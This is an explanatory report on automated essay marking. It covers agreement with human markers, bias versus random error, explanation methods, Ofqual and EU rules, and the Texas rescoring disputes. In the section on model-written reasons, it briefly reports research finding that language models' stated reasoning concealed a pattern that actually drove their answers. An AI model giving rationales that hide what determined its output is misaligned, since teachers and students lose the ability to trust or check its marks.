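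Christodoulou and Wheadon say that two people agree on about 85 percent of choices between pieces of creative writing, and that the AI agrees with people on 82 to 83 percent. Schools Week reported an earlier trial with Year 7 students in which the AI agreed with 81 percent of 3,640 human decisions. Human judges had agreed with one another 87 percent of the time in the previous assessment. In history, the AI agreed with people 77 percent of the time.

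The AI agrees with a person slightly less often than a second person does. If it applied the same standards as people, only more consistently, it should agree more often, because a second person would make slips of their own. Some of its consistency therefore probably comes from repeatedly applying standards that people don't share. Christodoulou and Wheadon attribute most of the big disagreements to people who pressed the wrong button or were misled by bad handwriting, but such slips can't explain the gap, because they would reduce agreement between two people even more.

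Cheaper models have allowed No More Marking to have each piece of writing judged many times, which the company says weeds out inconsistent judgments. Its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) also describes an error that repetition can't remove. Software transcribes the children's handwriting before the judging, and it sometimes improves the writing by adding sense that was not there. Every judgment of that transcript repeats the error. The company has a system to catch such errors, and in its standard arrangement people do 10 percent of the judging and see each piece of writing twice.

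### A steady marker can be steadily wrong

The clearest demonstration comes from the physics study that explains why a temperature of 0 guarantees nothing. Researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark answers to structured questions with no solution, with the correct solution, or with a false one, and repeated the marking at several temperatures. This table gives the average error as a fraction of the available marks:

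| What the model received | Range of average errors across temperatures |
|---|---|
| Correct solution | .110 to .112 |
| No solution | .185 to .197 |
| False solution | .358 to .369 |

Even when the false solution more than tripled the average error, that error barely changed between temperatures. Two human markers differed by only .051. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) also found that repeated calls to a model agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa between .886 and .969, but the researchers note that the stable patterns could be correct or incorrect.

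Agreement between different models is better evidence than repetition, though models can share errors. OPRAISE's three models had an ICC of .91, but all three put an essay in the same degree class only 56 percent of the time. Their combined marks had a quadratic weighted kappa with the human marks of only .61 at Cambridge, .42 at Nottingham and .33 at Manchester Metropolitan. Combining the models did not remove the compression, because all three had it.

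### Which kind of error does more harm

Suppose a student completes ten tasks and a different person marks each one, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The errors partly cancel, so the error in the student's average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. If an engine instead marks every task 0.1 too low, the average will also be 0.1 too low for every student the bias affects, even after a hundred tasks.

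This table shows how often each kind of error gives a student the wrong result, if the random errors follow a bell curve:

| Student's true average | Random error, one task | Random error, ten tasks | Bias of −0.1, any number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 above the pass mark | 34% | 10% | Never |
| 0.05 above the pass mark | 46% | 38% | Always |
| 0.05 below the pass mark | 46% | 38% | Never |

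When one essay decides the result, random error does more harm than a bias of 0.1, because it can fail a student who is comfortably above the pass mark and the bias can't. After ten tasks, the typical random error for one student is still larger than the bias, and the two become equal only after 25.

Bias does more harm than random error when people compare groups or when small losses build up over years. Averaging the marks of 100 students who each complete ten tasks reduces the random error to about 0.016 but leaves the bias at 0.1. If the engine marks only English learners 0.1 too low, every school with many of them will look worse than it should. Random error also passes some students who should fail, while this bias only lowers marks.

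The calculation understates human error if one teacher marks all ten tasks, because a harsh teacher's severity does not average out, although it affects one class and not a whole state. The calculation may also overstate the engine's error. An error the engine repeats each time it scores one essay may go the other way on the student's next essay. Errors like that shrink over ten tasks just as human ones do, leaving only the part that always goes in the same direction.

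A second marker or several more runs can reduce random error. Rerunning a biased engine returns the same low mark, so detecting the bias requires marks from another source. Kucia and colleagues recommend having people mark a small sample, then adjusting all the model's marks by the difference between its average and theirs. On the ELLIPSE essays, five were usually enough to detect that a model was too harsh. Five are too few to estimate how harsh it is, and on ASAP 2.0 one combination of model and prompt needed 1,460. A single correction also can't undo compression, because weak essays need to lose marks and strong ones need to gain them. If the engine is harsh only to a small group, a correction based on the overall average will give nearly everyone else slightly too many marks and leave that group's marks almost as low as before.

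## What students and the public can find out about a machine's mark

An engine that is always wrong in the same way looks the same to a student as one that is always right. To tell them apart, she needs information that the mark doesn't contain. If the essay about phones gets a 3, the student, her parents or a journalist could ask four questions:

1. Did a machine mark the essay?
2. How well did the machine do in tests, including for each group of students?
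3. How does it work?
4. Why did this essay get a 3?

Williamson, following the British government's definitions, distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency means giving the right people appropriate information about a system, such as when and why it is used, which covers the first two questions. Explainability is how far those people can understand how the system reaches decisions, which covers the last two. The audience also matters, because an exam board's statisticians may have all the evidence they want about an engine that the students it marks do not understand.

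A system can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. Students can get complete answers to the third and fourth questions from a rule that gives one mark for "oxygen", even if nobody has ever tested it. Kwako and Ormerod answered the second for their XLNet engine by publishing the gaps between groups, but nobody could tell a student why it gave her essay a 3. A teacher who quietly pastes essays into a chatbot can get a fluent answer to the fourth, but the class doesn't know that a machine was involved, and probably nobody has tested that prompt on any group of students.

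### What two states publish

Testing specialists largely agree that students should know when an engine marks their work. Information about how well it marks is usually found in technical reports, which are long and not written for parents.

The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *2023 Next-Generation MCAS and MCAS-Alt Technical Report* (2024) has a section on scoring with the Intelligent Essay Assessor, the state's engine. No heading in the part on scoring mentions student groups. Groups come up later, in sections on differential item functioning and "subgroup reliability", which a reader could easily mistake for a check on the engine.

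Subgroup reliability measures how consistently the whole test ranks students within each group. If an engine took half a mark off every essay by an English learner, English learners would still rank in the same order among themselves, and their reliability figure would not change. An analysis of differential item functioning might detect the loss, because the essay would look unusually hard for English learners compared with the rest of the test. But it couldn't show whether the engine, the human markers or the essay question was responsible.

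Texas has published more detailed accuracy figures, broken down by grade and question. Its list of measures includes the standardized mean difference, but analysts can use that to detect group bias only if they calculate it separately for each group.

ETS's table of GRE marks by group is still the clearest published answer to the second question. A parent needs to understand only averages to read it. A second column of gaps, corrected for noise in the human marks, would improve it.

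Outsiders learn much less from a single agreement figure. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose members include technology companies, mentions a project with over 91 percent agreement across tens of thousands of responses. It doesn't name the project, the marking scale or any student group.

### Adding up the weights

With a feature-based engine, the third and fourth questions have exact answers. Take the invented formula from the discussion of e-rater, in which each feature is in standard deviations from the average:

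mark = 3.5 + 0.6 × length + 0.2 × vocabulary − 0.3 × errors

An essay with a length of 1.5, vocabulary of 1 and errors of 1.5 gets 4.15. Compared with an average essay, its length added 0.90, its vocabulary added 0.20 and its errors took away 0.45. The student can also work out what would have changed the mark, for example that she would have got 4.60 with an average number of errors.

The explanation is complete, but it may not justify the mark. The student can see that length mattered twice as much as errors, which she might reasonably object to, and she can use this to raise her next mark without writing any better. Companies have another reason to keep the formula secret, since competitors could copy it.

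Neural engines have no such list of features. One compromise is to train a network to judge things that people understand, such as how well an essay is organized, and then combine those judgments in an ordinary formula. Everyone can then see how much organization counted toward the mark, although nobody can fully inspect how the network judged it. Similarly, in the Duolingo English Test, each judgment from a language model can affect the total only through the one part of writing ability it belongs to, so the company can measure and explain each part's contribution.

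Williamson describes a less demanding proposal by Ferrara and Qunbar, that marks should count as valid if they are at least as accurate as human ones and if "significant portions" of the engine's features are explainable and relevant to the skill. Researchers could quantify the second condition by measuring how much of the variation in marks the explainable features account for.

Features can explain nearly all the variation in an engine's marks and still miss a bias. The hypothetical engine that took half a point off group B's essays gave marks that correlated at .98 with the human marks. Features that captured everything the human markers saw would explain about 96 percent of the variation in the engine's marks, and the entire bias would be in the other 4 percent.

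### Removing words to see what changes

Saliency methods try to show which words in an essay mattered most to a mark, often by shading them. Many of them work by changing the text and marking it again. One, called LIME, makes many copies of the essay with random words missing, has the engine mark them all, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, gives each piece of text its average effect over every order in which the pieces could be added:

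φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here f is the engine's mark, n is the number of pieces, and the sum runs over every set S of the other pieces.

Suppose only two parts of the phone essay can be removed, the passage about the brother and the sentence about the window. The engine gives the essay 2.0 without either, 3.0 with only the passage, 2.5 with only the sentence and 3.2 with both. The passage raises the score by 1.0 if it is added first and 0.7 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 0.85. The sentence raises the score by 0.5 or 0.2, so its value is 0.35. The two values add up to 1.2, the whole difference between 2.0 and 3.2.

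In practice, the pieces are usually single words. The phone essay has 49 words, and each can be kept or removed, which gives about 560 trillion combinations, so the software has to estimate the values from a sample. Most of those combinations are also gibberish, and how the engine marks gibberish may be a poor guide to how it marks real essays.

Even perfectly accurate saliency values would show only which words affected the mark, not why. If "diabetic" has a high value, the engine may be giving credit for a good counterexample or simply for an uncommon word. Methods that approximate the engine with a simpler model can also misdescribe it. Williamson cites testing researchers who judged in 2024 that saliency values could not yet explain machine marks satisfactorily.

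Deleting text is more useful for narrower questions. Ofqual's rules require marking to take account of all the evidence a student is allowed to submit, and Williamson notes that a black-box engine might base its mark on only the first half of an answer. A board could check for this by replacing the second halves of some answers with much worse ones, and the engine would fail the check if the marks stayed the same.

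### Reasons that the model writes

A prompted model can explain its mark in good English, and this is the explanation students are most likely to see. For the phone essay, it might write that the brother is a strong example, but that the argument needs developing further and the slip in "to" shows weak control of language.

If the model writes the mark before the reason, the reason can't have caused the mark. The model is writing a plausible defense of a mark it has already given, and if it had by chance given a 4 instead of a 3, it would probably have defended the 4. Asking for the reason first is better because the model then produces the mark with the reason as part of its input. But the input also includes the whole essay, and something the reason doesn't mention may influence the mark more.

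In a 2023 study that Williamson cites, Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to choose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Researchers who studied GPT-4's reasons for its marks also warned that a rationale may hide that a decision was based on "biasing features".

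A teacher can test a reason the model gives for a mark. If the reason is that the student wrote "to" instead of "too", she can correct the word and have both versions of the essay marked several times. If the average mark doesn't change, the error probably didn't affect the original mark.

The reason a model gives for a mark may justify the mark even if it didn't cause it. Anyone can compare the reason with the essay and the rubric, and if the argument is underdeveloped, a 3 may be fair. That may be enough for a student deciding whether to complain. But the comparison doesn't help find bias, because a model that marked her down for non-native phrasing could produce the same explanation.

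### Whether human markers do any better

Some philosophers think critics hold machines to a higher standard than they hold people. People invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. In a psychology experiment from 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position when researchers asked why. A marker who has just given an essay a 3 may be no better at explaining the score. Zerilli and colleagues argue that if human decisions set the standard for transparency, AI already meets it in some respects.

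Williamson describes two replies to the comparison between machines and people. Maclure argues that it considers only one person's thinking. A judge may be biased or tired, but courts have procedures designed to limit the damage. Exam boards likewise train their markers, standardize them and monitor their work. Adams adds that someone other than the person who made a decision can explain it. Markers share norms about what good writing is, so another marker can often work out why an essay got a 3.

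Maclure's reply is right about what to compare, but it doesn't settle the question against machines, because an exam board can apply procedures to an engine too. Adams's reply is harder to answer, because if an engine's standard comes from associations that no teacher shares, a second teacher can't reconstruct it, however careful the board's procedures are.

### Steering 25 models from the inside

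Researchers can study a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it reads an essay, instead of relying on the model's own account. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, October 2026) uses this method with 25 open-weight models and 75 responses to BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. It examines whether the models represent the criteria human markers use, such as grammar, vocabulary, cohesion and the relevance of the argument, and whether each criterion separately controls the mark.

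The researchers first tried to predict the human marks from the activations. This worked well for the longest task, an essay of about 214 words, where the best layer explained an average of 77 percent of the variation in human marks. For short answers of about 47 words, the figure was 43 percent. Choosing the best of 16 to 42 layers inflates these figures, but the essay predictions were better than chance in all 25 models.

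The researchers then had a language model make 104 worse versions of 26 strong responses, with each version damaged on a single criterion. Two trained markers identified the damaged criterion every time. For each criterion, subtracting the average activations for the damaged versions from those for the originals gives a direction that represents improvement, such as better grammar. In the two longer tasks, different criteria had partly separate directions.

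The last step, called steering, added one of these directions to the activations while a model marked a damaged response. It tested whether a response with bad grammar, for example, gains more from a push toward better grammar than from a push toward better vocabulary. For five of the six criteria, pushing in the matching direction raised the mark, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. But across all the comparisons, the matching direction raised the mark by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, or about 2 percent of the effect. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the largest effect, and the direction for relevance of argument had no detectable effect.

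Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have one shared control that can be adjusted in several ways, rather than a separate control for each criterion. They acknowledge that this may reproduce the halo effect, in which a human marker's overall impression influences their judgment of every criterion.

The steering test isn't decisive, because it measured only the overall mark. The formula with length, vocabulary and errors would fail it even though the three features are completely separate, because raising vocabulary adds the same amount to the total however many errors the essay has. The test works only if criteria have ceilings, so that a response with excellent vocabulary can't gain much from more of it. It's reasonable to expect ceilings in a rubric with a top level, but a model might simply add up the features without them. A stronger test would collect a separate mark for each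 criterion and check whether steering grammar changes only the grammar mark.

The models are also unlike the ones that schools use. They are fairly small, with at most about 10 billion parameters, and had not been tuned to follow instructions. Their marks had a median correlation of only .41 with the human marks. The seven models that agreed best with people showed the same pattern, which suggests that weak marking isn't the whole cause, but none of them reached a correlation of .8. The safest conclusion from the study is that a model can contain information about a criterion without using it as the rubric specifies. If software gives a separate mark for grammar, there should therefore be evidence that the mark depends on grammar.

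### What No More Marking's AI judges respond to

Comparative judgment is especially hard to explain because it has no rubric. A student's score comes from many choices between her writing and other people's, so if she asks why she got 493, the literal answer is that judges preferred her writing to some pieces but not to others.

Christodoulou and Wheadon have used three kinds of evidence to try to find out what their company's AI judges base their decisions on, without examining the models' inner workings. First, the AI judges agree with people almost as often as people agree with one another. Second, children's scores correlated from one session to the next about equally well whether schools used AI or human judges. Third, in Australian schools, the AI scores for Years 2 to 6 rose quickly at first and then more slowly, as research on children's writing predicts.

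All this makes it unlikely that the judges respond to something absurd, but it doesn't show what they do respond to. Christodoulou and Wheadon warn that an AI could produce highly reliable scores by measuring nothing but length. Scores based on length might also pass much of their three checks, since older children write more, children who write a lot one year tend to do so the next, and people often prefer the longer piece. According to the University of Cambridge account of OPRAISE's study of psychology essays, the models' marks rose with length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity.

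After every assessment, Christodoulou also reads the best and worst pieces and those on which AI and people disagreed most. She has looked for ways to trick the AI judges and has found none. These checks are good practice, but ETS learned more about e-rater by inviting 27 other people to try to fool it. Christodoulou's company plans to run adversarial tests, and a good first test would use pairs in which the longer piece is clearly worse.

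In *Explaining Holistic Essay Scores in Comparative Judgment Assessments*, De Vrindt, Bouwer and colleagues train models on measurable features of essays to predict marks on a set of rubrics, then use those marks to explain the comparative scores. A teacher could then tell a student that her score goes with strong ideas and weak organization. As with a saliency map from a second model, the explanation identifies features that tend to accompany high scores, which may not be the features the judges noticed.

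### Ofqual's rule for England

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that AI may not be the only marker of a student's work. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that the rule follows partly from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person", which excludes software. Gateway applies the rule to work marked by schools and colleges as well as to its own marking. In its 2024 policy paper, Ofqual said that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could also make AI marking unfair. Ofqual does not class as AI any marking that uses fixed criteria set by experts, so the "oxygen" rule is still allowed.

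In the January 2026 working paper, Williamson concludes that no evidence yet supports a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and that boards would need evidence for each qualification and its students. Williamson is more positive about using AI to check human marking.

Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026. The regulator's summary keeps the same five objectives, including fairness and innovation, but now also refers to efficiency, productivity and growth. The rule itself seems likely to stay for now. *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, states that the regulatory approach "remains the same".

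Industry would like to move faster than Ofqual. The e-Assessment Association welcomed Ofqual's AI policy update but wants evidence from live use, and argues that double marking and moderation exist because human judgment is imperfect too. RM, which is adding AI marking to its exam software, notes in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to adopt AI marking sooner than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

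The rule guarantees a student in England that a person has judged her work, but she can't learn from the rule alone whether an engine was also used or why she got her mark.

### European law

The EU's AI Act classifies systems intended to "evaluate learning outcomes" as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). As of December 2026, a school in the EU can still use an essay-scoring engine whose maker has not met these requirements.

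The Act exempts certain systems that pose no significant risk. Its preamble gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from a usual grading pattern. An engine that only flags unusual marks given by people may therefore be exempt from the duties that apply to an engine that gives marks itself.

The amendment also makes testing by group easier. A company can't calculate a gap for disabled students without knowing who is disabled, and data protection law tightly restricts how it can use that information. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the new text widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

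Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision when the exception is for a contract or consent. The article would probably cover an engine that alone decides whether a student passes a final exam, but probably not one that marks a weekly exercise. Having a teacher automatically approve the engine's decisions doesn't change whether the article applies, because regulators expect human involvement to be meaningful.

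Judgments of the EU's highest court make these rights more concrete. In 2017 it held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data, which the candidate can in principle ask to see. In 2023 it held, in a case about credit scores, that producing a score can be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a test company's mark might count as an automated decision if a university relies heavily on it to admit students.

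The third judgment, in 2025, also concerned credit. The court held that a person is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. For the phone essay, that would mean telling the student what mark she would have got with fewer errors or a second example.

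The two laws cover the four questions unevenly:

| Question | AI Act, for high-risk systems | GDPR, for solely automated decisions with significant effects |
|---|---|---|
| Did a machine mark the essay? | The school must tell the student | The student must be able to find out |
| How well did it do in tests? | The maker must tell the school, including results for particular groups where appropriate | No specific right |
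| How does it work? | The maker must give the school enough information to interpret the marks | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| Why this mark? | A right to an explanation of the engine's role and the main elements of the decision, if the effects are significant | An account of the procedure and principles actually applied |

Students have the weakest claim to the group results in the second row, because these go to the school and neither law requires the school to pass them on. The explanation in the last row may not exist. A company can give a true account of how a feature-based engine arrived at a mark. With a prompted model, it can easily supply a clear account but has no reliable way yet to show that the account is true.

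## Who finds wrong marks, and who gets them corrected

A student who has an explanation for her mark may still have no way to change it. In most school tests, a wrong mark is corrected only if someone sees the work, suspects the mark and can afford to ask for another reading. Texas has the most evidence on how often this happens and who benefits.

### Texas since December 2023

The STAAR tests that Texas introduced in 2023 require far more writing than the earlier ones, including an essay in every grade from 3 to 8. In December 2023, an engine began marking most of that writing. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine marks every English-language answer first, and the agency then sends at least 25 percent of the answers to people. These include answers that look unusual or off-topic and those the engine marks with low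 confidence, often because they fall between two marks. A person's mark replaces the engine's.

The engine was first used on exams for high school students, and an unusually large number of their essays got zero. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that state officials gave reasons other than the engine for the low marks, including that many of the students were retaking the exam. Districts could do little to check. In a letter to districts, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), the Texas Education Agency offered appointments to view the essays that had scored zero, but it would not explain the marks or take rescoring requests at these appointments. It kept all the other essays secret because it might reuse the questions.

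The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that the number of students in grades 3 to 8 with a zero on a written answer rose by nearly 20 percent in spring 2024, after a sharp rise the year before. The state blamed its new rubric. NBC DFW reported that the old rubric gave some credit for any attempt, while the new one gives zero to an off-topic answer even if its grammar is perfect.

The rubric probably explains much of the 2023 rise in zeros, which came before the engine was introduced. It is a weaker explanation for 2024, because the same rubric seems to have applied in both years. The engine may not be responsible either, because it refers apparently off-topic answers to human scorers, who probably gave many of the zeros.

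A group of districts sued the state in 2024, partly over computer scoring, and lost in July 2025. According to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), the court cited Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests. Ho attributed the low marks to a real decline in achievement. Fort Worth's superintendent disagreed, saying the district's other tests showed students improving.

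Meanwhile, districts began asking for people to mark reading answers again:

| Spring tests | Requests to rescore | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | no statewide figure | |
| 2025 | 21,620 | about 6,200 by late July | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 | 21% |

The state's count for 2024 may not be comparable with the districts' own figures. Dallas says it alone asked for reviews of more than 4,600 answers that year, so the state may count a test with several disputed answers as one request.

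Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth to press coverage and to superintendents talking to one another. Better access to students' answers may also have helped. The Texas Education Agency (2025) announced that from spring 2026 districts could download written answers for a whole school or district, which makes it much easier to look for suspicious marks.

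### Does the computer make more mistakes?

Of the scores that rose in 2026, a computer had given 58 percent of the original marks and people had given 42 percent. This may look like evidence against the engine, but it depends on how many of the disputed answers the engine had marked in the first place, and the state's published totals do not include that number. If c is the computer's share of the disputed answers, then:

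share of computer marks raised = (0.58 × 13,300) / (c × 64,489)

The same calculation for people uses 0.42 and 1 − c. These are the results for four possible values of c, treating each request as one answer:

| Computer's share of disputed answers | Computer marks raised | Human marks raised |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 85% | 14% | 58% |

The engine marks roughly three-quarters of all written answers. If it also marked three-quarters of the disputed ones, marks given by people were raised about twice as often as marks given by the engine. This would not show that people make more mistakes, because the agency deliberately sends human markers the unusual and borderline answers, on which any two markers are more likely to disagree.

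The overall success rate is also hard to interpret. CoGrader quotes figures showing that two trained Texas markers give the same mark 63 to 75 percent of the time. If the second marker is equally likely to be more generous or harsher, a second reading would raise between 12 and 19 percent of marks in a random sample of answers. Districts instead choose answers whose marks seem too low, so a success rate of 21 percent could come from ordinary disagreement between markers.

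The correction rate also fell as requests increased. The roughly 43,000 extra requests in 2026 led to about 7,000 extra corrections, or about one for every six requests. This would happen if districts sent in the most doubtful cases first and then widened their search.

The third-grade results are harder to explain this way. In 2025 Dallas sent in about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85 percent came back with higher scores. In nearly 40 percent of cases, the score rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Across the state, scores rose on about 70 percent of the third-grade tests that districts sent in. Ordinary disagreement between markers would raise at most half the scores in a random sample, and rarely by so much. Either the districts were very good at spotting errors, or something had gone wrong with the marking of that essay. The engine is trained on each question separately,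 so a fault could affect only one grade. But human markers also train for each question, and the available figures do not show whether the engine or people had marked these tests.

Chief Justice Scott Brister, writing for the court, made the more general objection that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. This is true of any single answer, but it is less persuasive across many answers, because random errors by the second markers would mostly cancel out. The bigger obstacle is that districts choose which answers to have rescored and scores can only rise, so the published results leave out most of the cases in which the first mark was fair or too high.

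Texas could settle the question with data it largely has already. The simplest step would be to publish how many disputed answers had been marked by a computer and how many by a person, with the second group divided by the reason they went to a person. A better test would use the answers that have both kinds of mark, which include every answer marked by a person, because the engine marks everything first. Several experts could mark a random sample of a few thousand of these without seeing either mark. The agency could then publish how far above or below the experts' average the engine and the ordinary marker were for each group of students.

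### How the state defends the engine

Jake Kobersky, a spokesperson for the Texas Education Agency, says that marking everything by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. Students took more than 3.2 million reading tests in spring 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). The extra cost would be about $5 to $6 per reading test, or less if the estimate also covers written answers in science and social studies. If people and the engine are about equally accurate, the main effects of spending that money would be slower results and some gain in public confidence.

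Officials also point out that marks changed on less than 0.5 percent of the written answers on the reading tests. This figure is a poor measure of accuracy because it counts only the errors that somebody challenged. Districts sent in requests equal to about 2 percent of the reading tests. If they had sent in none, the figure would have been zero, however badly the engine had marked.

The agency told the superintendent of Alpine, a small district in West Texas, that human marks had also led to rescoring requests, and that differences came from "the inherent variability in evaluating writing". The 42 percent supports the first point, and decades of research on human inconsistency support the second. But as the superintendent replied, the state uses the marks in school ratings without allowing for error.

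### The $50 fee

In Texas, district staff must submit a parent's rescoring request to the state. They must include a purchase order number, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. The agency charges the district $50 unless the score improves.

If the agency charged this fee for every unsuccessful request in 2026, districts owed about $2.6 million, or roughly $190 for each score that went up. Arlington, a large district near Dallas, paid more than $170,000 to have people re-mark 4,300 tests, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. Six of its schools rose by a letter grade in the state ratings, one of them from F to D. But the Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* reports that a problem at the agency kept the new marks out of the ratings first released in August 2025,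 so the district had to file a second appeal.

No published figures seem to break down rescoring requests by district wealth, but the partial evidence points more to district size and determination. Dallas sent in 5,420 tests in 2025 and Arlington 4,370. If the state counts requests as the districts do, these two accounted for about 45 percent of the total in a state with more than a thousand districts. Dallas does not serve mostly wealthy families, but its superintendent decided that the financial risk was worth taking, and some other superintendents followed. Alpine, with about 900 students, sent in 79 tests, and about 37 percent of them went up. At $50 each, the tests that did not go up would have cost the district about $2,500.

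Wealth may matter more when families have to decide for themselves. Ben Jones is the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, where the vast majority of students come from low-income families. He doubts that parents there would risk $50 to have a test rescored. The district was willing to pay, and it sent in 59 of the school's tests. Scores rose on 22 of them, and seven students went from failing English to passing. Some of the students could drop a remedial class, and one could stay in a class period with the basketball team.

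Language is a barrier as well as money. Texas parents can see their child's answers to the spring tests online (Texas Education Agency, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025), but a parent who reads little English will struggle to tell whether an English essay deserved a 2 or a 4. Many of these parents' children are English learners, whose marks are among those that researchers most suspect of bias.

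A district's interests also differ from its students'. Arlington's superintendent says the district wanted someone else to look at the tests of students "in a marginal range". Concentrating on students near a boundary makes sense if the district wants to improve its ratings or help students pass. But a student who passes comfortably then has less chance of a second reading than one near the boundary, even if both essays were marked three points too low.

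### Why a second reading is an advantage

The agency does not lower scores on review. This protects students who request a second reading, but it also gives them a reason to request one even when the first mark was fair.

Suppose two markers each make random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 of a mark, and neither is biased. A student with one reading gets her true score on average. A student with two readings keeps the higher mark, which on average exceeds the true score by:

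0.5 / √π ≈ 0.28

If one district had every essay reread and another had none reread, students in the first would average 0.28 of a mark more for work of the same quality. This is nearly three times the bias of 0.1 in the earlier comparison between bias and random error. Real districts send only some essays for rereading, so the actual advantage is smaller. But an engine that scores every group the same way can still produce unequal marks if some groups have more of their essays reread than others.

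Lowering marks as well as raising them would remove this advantage, but it would probably discourage families from asking. Giving a second reading to everyone in the same position, whether or not they ask, avoids both problems.

### Correcting marks without a request

Texas has begun to do this for some students. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that a new law, House Bill 8, requires people to rescore certain tests automatically from the 2027–28 school year. The agency started early, with the December 2025 exams, and now rescores the essay whenever a student's total is within one point of the next performance level. Students generally have to score above the lowest level in English I and English II to graduate, so one point can matter a great deal.

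For students one point short of a pass, the change removes the fee, the purchase order and the need for anyone to suspect an error. It doesn't help a student whose essay is marked 4 points too low and whose total is 3 points short of a pass, because someone still has to notice the error.

The automatic rescores are also better evidence about the engine than the requests, because the agency chooses the essays by the student's total, not by whether the essay looks badly marked. For the December 2025 exams, the Texas Education Agency (2026) sent each district a report with the original and new marks for these essays. Combining the reports and separating the essays by first marker would give a much fairer comparison than the 58 percent, although students just below a boundary are slightly more likely to have had a mark that was too low.

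A different review in 2026 helped about twice as many students as the 64,489 requests did, and no parent or district had to ask for it. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that about 27,200 students gained credit after content experts rechecked questions that ask for a typed number, word or phrase. The engine had marked none of these answers, so the errors are not evidence of how accurate it is.

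A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature proposed requiring the state to tell parents when a machine had marked their child's writing, and letting a student who failed have a person mark it again at no cost to the parent. This would remove the fee and make parents aware of the machine marking, but they would still have to ask in writing, so it would probably help confident families most.

New Jersey relies on an automatic check before students see their marks. GovTech reported that for the state's new tests in spring 2026, the contractor, Cambium, assumed that about a quarter of written answers would go to human markers. That is more than in 2025, when an engine alone marked about 90 percent of the essays. Part of the benefit depends on which answers the system flags as unusual or borderline. The check works when the engine has low confidence in a mark, but if it gives a strong essay a low mark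 with high confidence, the essay may never reach a person unless the state also sends a random sample to human markers.

### One teacher in Lowell

Massachusetts studied its scoring engine for some time before relying on it. In the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019), the state's education commissioner described a trial in which the engine rescored close to 400,000 answers and met the accuracy and consistency criteria on nearly all measures. The commissioner also promised the board results for each student group.

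In the summer of 2025, the system failed in a way that such trials can't predict. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Boston.com article, reports that a technical problem led to wrong marks on about 1,400 of the 750,000 essays in the state tests. In mid-July, an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed that some students' marks did not fit their essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, looked at three of them. One mark seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

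The state had sent districts preliminary results and given them time to report problems, and Lowell reported this one within the deadline. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and rescored the 1,400 affected essays across 145 districts. The state said the error affected one or two students per district, but the average was nearly ten essays per district.

People also mark 10 percent of the state's essays as a check. If that sample was random, it should have included about 140 of the wrongly marked essays among its 75,000. Even if the human and machine marks differed on all 140, the overall rate of agreement would have fallen by less than 0.2 of a percentage point, too little to notice. The state would have been more likely to catch the fault by looking at individual essays on which the two marks were far apart. A larger sample would not help much if the state looked only at averages,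 although Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10 percent might not be enough.

The Massachusetts error was a technical fault, which is different from bias. The software did not do what its makers intended, and once they fixed it, the affected students could get the correct marks. A biased engine can work as its makers intended and still give the same low mark each time it runs. A technical fault can also hurt one group more than another, for example if it affects only one version of the test, but no public information suggests that this one did.

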